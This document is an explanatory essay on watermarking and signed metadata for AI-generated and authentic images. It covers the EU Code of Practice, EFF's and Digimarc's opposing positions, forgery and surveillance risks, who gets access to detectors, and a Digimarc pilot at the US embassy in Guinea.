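Layering is now part of European policy. The EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026. Companies can show compliance by signing up to the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in June. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the part on marking.

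The drafters accepted that no single technique currently meets the Act's four requirements, that marking be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Signatories must therefore give AI images both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, with a narrow exception for some closed products. They may also use fingerprinting or logging, in which a company keeps a record of what its system produced, but neither is sufficient alone. This is Digimarc's three-layer approach with fingerprinting made optional, which seems sensible given how much fingerprints depend on registration. The Code also allows for a single technique in future, if a company can prove that it performs as well as the combination.

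The Code requires robustness testing but sets no pass mark. Signatories have to test their marking against compression, cropping, screenshots and printing, and assess it against deliberate copying, removal and regeneration. Companies can use their own internal tests until recognised benchmarks exist, and the requirements apply to the layers taken together, not to each one. A company could sign the Code without the public ever learning how strong its watermark is.

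Fritz, who wrote a study for the Commission to inform the Code, called current watermarks "moderately robust". He thought formal guarantees were unlikely and the arms race between attackers and defenders would continue. He also found it hard to imagine a watermark that fully survives when another AI model regenerates the picture. Still, he expected watermarks to reduce casual misuse, and noted that anyone who wants to hide an image's origin has to remove every layer. He finished the study in October 2025, and its views are his own, not the Commission's.

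The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains metadata standards for news photographs, says no technical solution yet meets all four of the Act's criteria. It sees the Code as a plan for working towards them, and says C2PA is the only technology that fits the rule on signed metadata.

The Code also deals with the problem behind the Adobe demonstration. The IPTC notes that a fact-checker currently has to upload a picture to each AI company's system in turn. Signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, and one permitted way to do this is to put a publicly readable signpost in the image. Digimarc can fairly cite the demonstration and its work on C2PA 2.1 as contributions to what the Code now requires. Makers of marking tools may sign the Code, but Digimarc had not done so by September 2026.

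Signatories must also offer free detection to the public if the public is likely to see their images. Young and colleagues want extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before the public gets access, because attackers could query the detector repeatedly. The Code encourages query limits. For a company whose detector needs a secret key, as Digimarc's newer marks do, the obvious choice is to keep the detector on its own servers and limit how often each user can query it. That would slow the attack, but an attacker with enough accounts could still carry it out.

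## Marking AI output or marking authentic content

Watermarks, manifests and fingerprints help only with pictures that somebody chose to mark or register. EFF objects to watermarking AI output mainly because people who set out to deceive won't mark their pictures, or will remove the marks. Digimarc largely agrees, and its third reply to the critics is to mark authentic content too. Marking both is better than marking AI output alone, but it gives attackers a reason to forge marks. Forgery also gets easier if every phone and computer can add and read the marks, as Digimarc proposes.

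### EFF's argument

Jacob Hoffman-Andrews argues in a post for EFF that someone passing off an AI picture as a photograph will try to remove any AI label. A watermark on AI output therefore has to survive deliberate attacks as well as ordinary edits. EFF thought that most watermarks so far had been easy to remove and that future ones would probably have similar problems.

The rest of the argument applies however strong the watermark is. Governments that run disinformation campaigns can build their own image generators, and EFF thinks such a campaign is "unlikely to be so polite as to watermark its output". Deceivers with less money can use an open-source generator. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks*, written for the 2024 election year, Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta note that users could turn off Stable Diffusion's watermark by disabling a single line of code. They would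 rather governments regulate particular harms, such as fake sexual images of real people.

EFF prefers the opposite approach, in which cameras attach signed metadata to real photographs. It calls this "more workable" because publishers want to keep evidence that their pictures are real. But it also calls the scheme "fiendishly complicated", since every program that edits the photograph has to preserve the chain of signatures. EFF also says most cameras will never produce the metadata, so a photograph without it may still be real.

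EFF accepts that AI labels may still help with pictures that people reshare without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a report for the Brookings Institution, Srinivasan (2024) gives that benefit more weight. Srinivasan aims to make most output from popular generators identifiable, but accepts that watermarks will be of limited use during an election or a disaster, when people have to decide quickly and a malicious actor can choose a generator that adds no mark. EFF and Srinivasan mostly agree about what watermarks can do, but differ on whether identifying the easy cases is worth the effort.

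### How much Digimarc concedes

McCormack's Senate statement already contains much of EFF's argument. In it, McCormack called marking AI output "necessary but not sufficient". McCormack expected that bad actors would always have access to generators that don't comply and that only some companies would mark their output, and also warned that false certainty can do much more damage than uncertainty.

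McCormack answered that nobody has ever built a trustworthy system of authenticity by marking only the inauthentic. Central banks, for example, put security features in genuine banknotes rather than relying on counterfeiters to label their fakes. Photographers and publishers should therefore have easy access to watermarking tools.

Digimarc wants authentic content marked as well as AI images. When it launched a browser extension for checking Content Credentials in November 2023, the company called for identifying all authentic content, "synthetic and non-synthetic" (Digimarc, 2023). Here "authentic" seems to cover any honestly labelled picture, including an AI-generated one.

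EFF's post compares the two approaches in a table. The version below adds Digimarc's combination of the two and separates unmarked AI images from unmarked photographs. It covers the case where nobody removes or forges a mark.

| Picture | Mark AI output only | Mark authentic content only | Mark both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI image, generator adds marks | AI mark | No mark | AI mark |
| AI image, generator adds none | No mark | No mark | No mark |
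| Photograph, camera or publisher adds marks | No mark | Authentic mark | Authentic mark |
| Any other photograph | No mark | No mark | No mark |

Marking both AI output and authentic content covers more pictures than marking only one. But a detector still can't distinguish a government's fake from a bystander's photograph if neither has a mark.

McCormack hoped to close such gaps by building watermarking into smartphones, computers, tablets, servers and televisions. People create and view all digital content on some device, so this would reach apps and websites that never adopt watermarking themselves. The device would mark an AI image when someone created it, offer to mark photographers' pictures when they published them, and notify viewers when a marked picture appeared on screen. McCormack thought manufacturers could deliver the software to billions of devices within weeks through an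 ordinary update. Digimarc offered free tools six weeks later, but its announcement, *Offering Free Digital Watermark Embedding and Detection Tools* (2024), names no manufacturer that had accepted the offer.

### From removal to forgery

Someone spreading a fake flood photograph has little reason to remove a newspaper's mark from a real one. EFF overstates this slightly when it says there is no incentive to remove marks of authenticity. A politician might want to remove the mark from a damaging photograph to dismiss it as fake, and an image thief might want to remove a Digimarc mark that carries copyright information. Still, a deceiver would usually rather add the newspaper's mark to the fake. Srinivasan wasn't sure how much this kind of forgery mattered, because evading detection was probably the more common attack. That view is reasonable for AI labels, but forgery is the main threat to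 a mark that certifies a picture as real.

Putting the embedding software on every device would help forgers. The Maryland researchers needed only an embedding tool to forge marks, and under McCormack's plan billions of people would have one. Young and colleagues warn that a watermarking method is also easier to reverse-engineer when it runs on the user's device. Protected hardware reduces the risk, and phones are easier to secure than PCs. Android and iOS can shield a program from the phone's owner, whereas a PC's owner can usually replace or modify any program on it.

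McCormack wanted creators to be able to mark their work as authentic when they publish it. If the software doesn't check their claims, anyone can mark an AI image as authentic without attacking the software. A camera that adds the mark when it takes the picture gives better evidence, but someone could still point the camera at a screen showing an AI image. A watermark alone therefore can't certify that a picture is authentic. Readers also need to know who vouches for the picture, which a signed manifest records.

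Device makers have begun marking authentic photographs, mostly with signed metadata. Young and colleagues list Google's Pixel 10 phone and cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon among recent products that support C2PA. PetaPixel's *Apple Seems to Be Making an iPhone Photo Authentication Feature* (2026) reports that a test version of iOS 27 mentions a feature called "Reference Image". It appears to send a photograph to Apple's servers with its sensor data and metadata, so that people can later confirm an iPhone took it.

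From 2028, a California law will require makers of new cameras, phones and recorders to offer users hidden provenance data. EFF's prediction that most cameras will never produce signed metadata may therefore prove too pessimistic. But Young and colleagues worry that the law may encourage websites to display unsigned metadata, which anyone can change.

### Pictures with no mark

The comparison with money breaks down for unmarked pictures. Every genuine banknote has security features, so a shopkeeper can refuse one that lacks them. Most genuine photographs have no mark. What a missing mark tells the viewer depends on how many genuine pictures have one:

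P(fake | no mark) = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − c))

Here f is the share of the pictures that are fake, and c is the share of genuine pictures on which the detector finds a mark. The formula assumes that no fake has a forged mark. If half the pictures are fake and only 2% of the genuine ones have a detectable mark, a missing mark raises the probability that a picture is fake from 50% to 50.5%, which is too little to be useful in practice. If 95% of the genuine ones have a detectable mark, the probability rises to 95%.

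Even with such wide coverage, a missing mark can be misleading when fakes are less common. If one picture in ten is fake and 95% of the genuine ones have a detectable mark, nearly a third of the unmarked pictures are genuine. Many of these may come from people who have old phones or good reason to stay anonymous.

In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) imagines online platforms soon flagging or favouring pictures with a verified origin. Young and colleagues expect viewers to grow more suspicious of content without one, which could discredit a citizen's real footage of an atrocity. C2PA's own list of possible harms includes a related danger, that access and privilege may determine whose information gets C2PA signals and therefore whom people believe.

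### Marks that expose a source

A record that proves where footage came from can also reveal who filmed it. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which the human-rights group launched in July 2026, explores this danger through seven scenarios. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, an article on the news site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) quotes one about a documentary filmmaker. Her production software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers who are trying to organise, then sends the clip, made without AI, to a press-freedom group, believing she is anonymous when the file contains her name.

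The report also considers deliberate surveillance. A government could require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry verified credentials, and the C2PA standard would not have to change. C2PA's list of harms also includes such laws. Someone who collected many manifests could also map an activist photographer's movements from the times, locations and device identifiers in them, even if each file revealed little.

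These risks come from the manifest, but Digimarc's watermark could make them harder to avoid. A cautious source can strip the metadata from a file, but if the watermark survives, anyone with a suitable detector can recover the stored manifest, including any name in it.

McCormack proposed making marking optional for photographers. The filmmaker also had an option, but it would have protected her only if the software had left her name out by default or clearly asked her first. Srinivasan notes that the C2PA standard allows anonymous content. WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* supports provenance technology, provided developers and regulators build in safeguards against misuse and surveillance.

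### Who gets the detector

A public detector helps attackers, but EFF points out two problems with keeping it private. People might have to share private messages with the watermarking company to check them, and social networks would have to check every post with the big AI companies. Detection on the user's own device would avoid both problems because nobody would have to send the picture anywhere, but it would also give every attacker a copy of the detector.

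In a 2006 Freedom to Tinker post, *How Watermarks Fail*, the computer scientist Edward Felten ranked watermark systems by how well they resist attack. The strongest systems publish only one version of each file, keep the mark's location secret and put no detector in public devices. Systems in which consumer devices check for the mark are much weaker, because an attacker can take a device apart or use it to test altered files. Systems that give each customer a differently marked copy are weaker still, because an attacker can compare copies to find the marks. The weakest systems do this and also tell everyone how to read the marks.

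McCormack's plan would put both detectors and embedding software in consumer devices. An attacker could use the embedding software to mark any picture and compare it with the original, which Felten called a "Rosetta Stone" attack. They might also be able to mark the same picture with several identifiers and compare the copies. Felten was writing mainly about copy protection, and a single comparison probably reveals less about newer neural watermarks because they vary from picture to picture. But an attacker with the embedding software can make as many comparisons as they like.

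McCormack wanted detection software to be "readily available" but did not want watermarks to use open-source technology. A company can meet both conditions by distributing a program without its source code, but determined users can often work out what the program does. Apple put an image-matching model on its users' devices in 2021, as part of a system to detect child abuse images. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers soon found ways to make different pictures match.

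Fairoze and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, wanted a detector that a company could safely give to everyone. They found no existing method that survives ordinary edits, resists forgery and lets anyone check the mark. They proved that one is possible if its components are good enough. It would work like this:

1. The publisher's software computes a compact description of the picture, like a visual fingerprint, and signs it with a private key.
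2. It hides the description and the signature in the picture as a watermark.
3. Anyone's detector can read the watermark and check the signature with the matching public key.
4. The detector computes a new description of the picture and compares it with the signed one. If someone has copied the watermark onto a different picture, the two descriptions shouldn't match.

Such a watermark has to hold a lot of data. The shortest established signature the researchers consider takes 384 bits before the description is added, whereas Adobe's TrustMark becomes error-prone at around 200. Storing the data online would avoid this limit. The harder problem is that attackers can alter images so that the models compute misleading descriptions. One leading model's AUROC for telling altered copies from different pictures fell from 0.986 to 0.057 after an attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 on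 the 0-to-255 scale. An attacker could use such changes to make a fake match a newspaper's signed description.

Even if publicly detectable watermarks worked, people could still remove them deliberately, which matters much more for AI labels than for marks of authenticity. These watermarks therefore suit authentic content better, which supports Digimarc's case for marking it. But Fairoze and colleagues also say that a watermark provider can't release its detector, or embed marks on users' devices, without weakening security, and that all known commercial watermarks restrict embedding or detection to trusted users.

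For now, a company can offer public checks while keeping the detector on its own servers. OpenAI lets anyone upload an image to see whether it has Content Credentials or a SynthID watermark associated with OpenAI's tools. Srinivasan suggests that a trusted organisation could maintain a register of detectors or run them itself. The organisation could charge for each check to make repeated testing expensive, and rules could forbid it to keep or sell submitted files. These precautions are sensible, but the automatic warnings that McCormack wanted would require the detector to check every picture on every screen. Fees and query limits would make that hard, and the company would see what people were looking at.

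### The embassy in Guinea

Digimarc began trying its system on authentic photographs at the US embassy in Conakry, Guinea, at the end of April 2025, according to its report *Safeguarding Public Trust Thanks to C2PA and Digital Watermarks* (2025). Embassy staff used a Digimarc tool to add Content Credentials and an invisible watermark to photographs of US officials. The photographs also displayed the embassy's logo and the address of a website for checking them. Facebook, a major source of news in Guinea, strips Content Credentials, so the website uses the watermark to recover them.

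In the Content Authenticity Initiative's interview *How the U.S. Embassy in Guinea fights misinformation with digital watermarks*, Digimarc's adviser Dom Guinard described the practical problems. Most Guineans go online by phone, where they can't easily install a browser extension. They also can't point a phone's camera at its own screen, so they have to download the picture, open the website and upload it there. Guinard said it would be better if mobile browsers and social networks checked pictures themselves.

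The tool can help someone confirm that a photograph came from the embassy, but it would have done little about the fake videos that prompted the pilot. Some falsely showed the French ambassador and Guinean politicians in compromising situations, and another included a claim that US forces were training Guinean forces to attack civilians. A search for the embassy's mark would have found nothing. Even for a picture supposedly from the embassy, a missing mark wouldn't prove much, because staff didn't mark all of its images.

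Digimarc also says users can confirm that nobody has altered a picture. But they can't confirm this from the recovered manifest if Facebook has compressed the picture, because the hash will no longer match. A forger could also copy the visible logo and web address onto a fake, which might convince people who don't check.

The two accounts differ on whether the embassy had already faced forgeries. Digimarc wrote in May 2025 that nobody had detected any manipulated embassy images, while Guinard mentioned "a few incidents" of counterfeit content. Both may be right if the counterfeits weren't images or appeared later. Digimarc calls the pilot a success, and Guinard cites positive comments on the embassy's social media. Neither reports how many people used the tool, how often it gave the right answer or whether it changed what anyone believed, and none of that information seems to be public.
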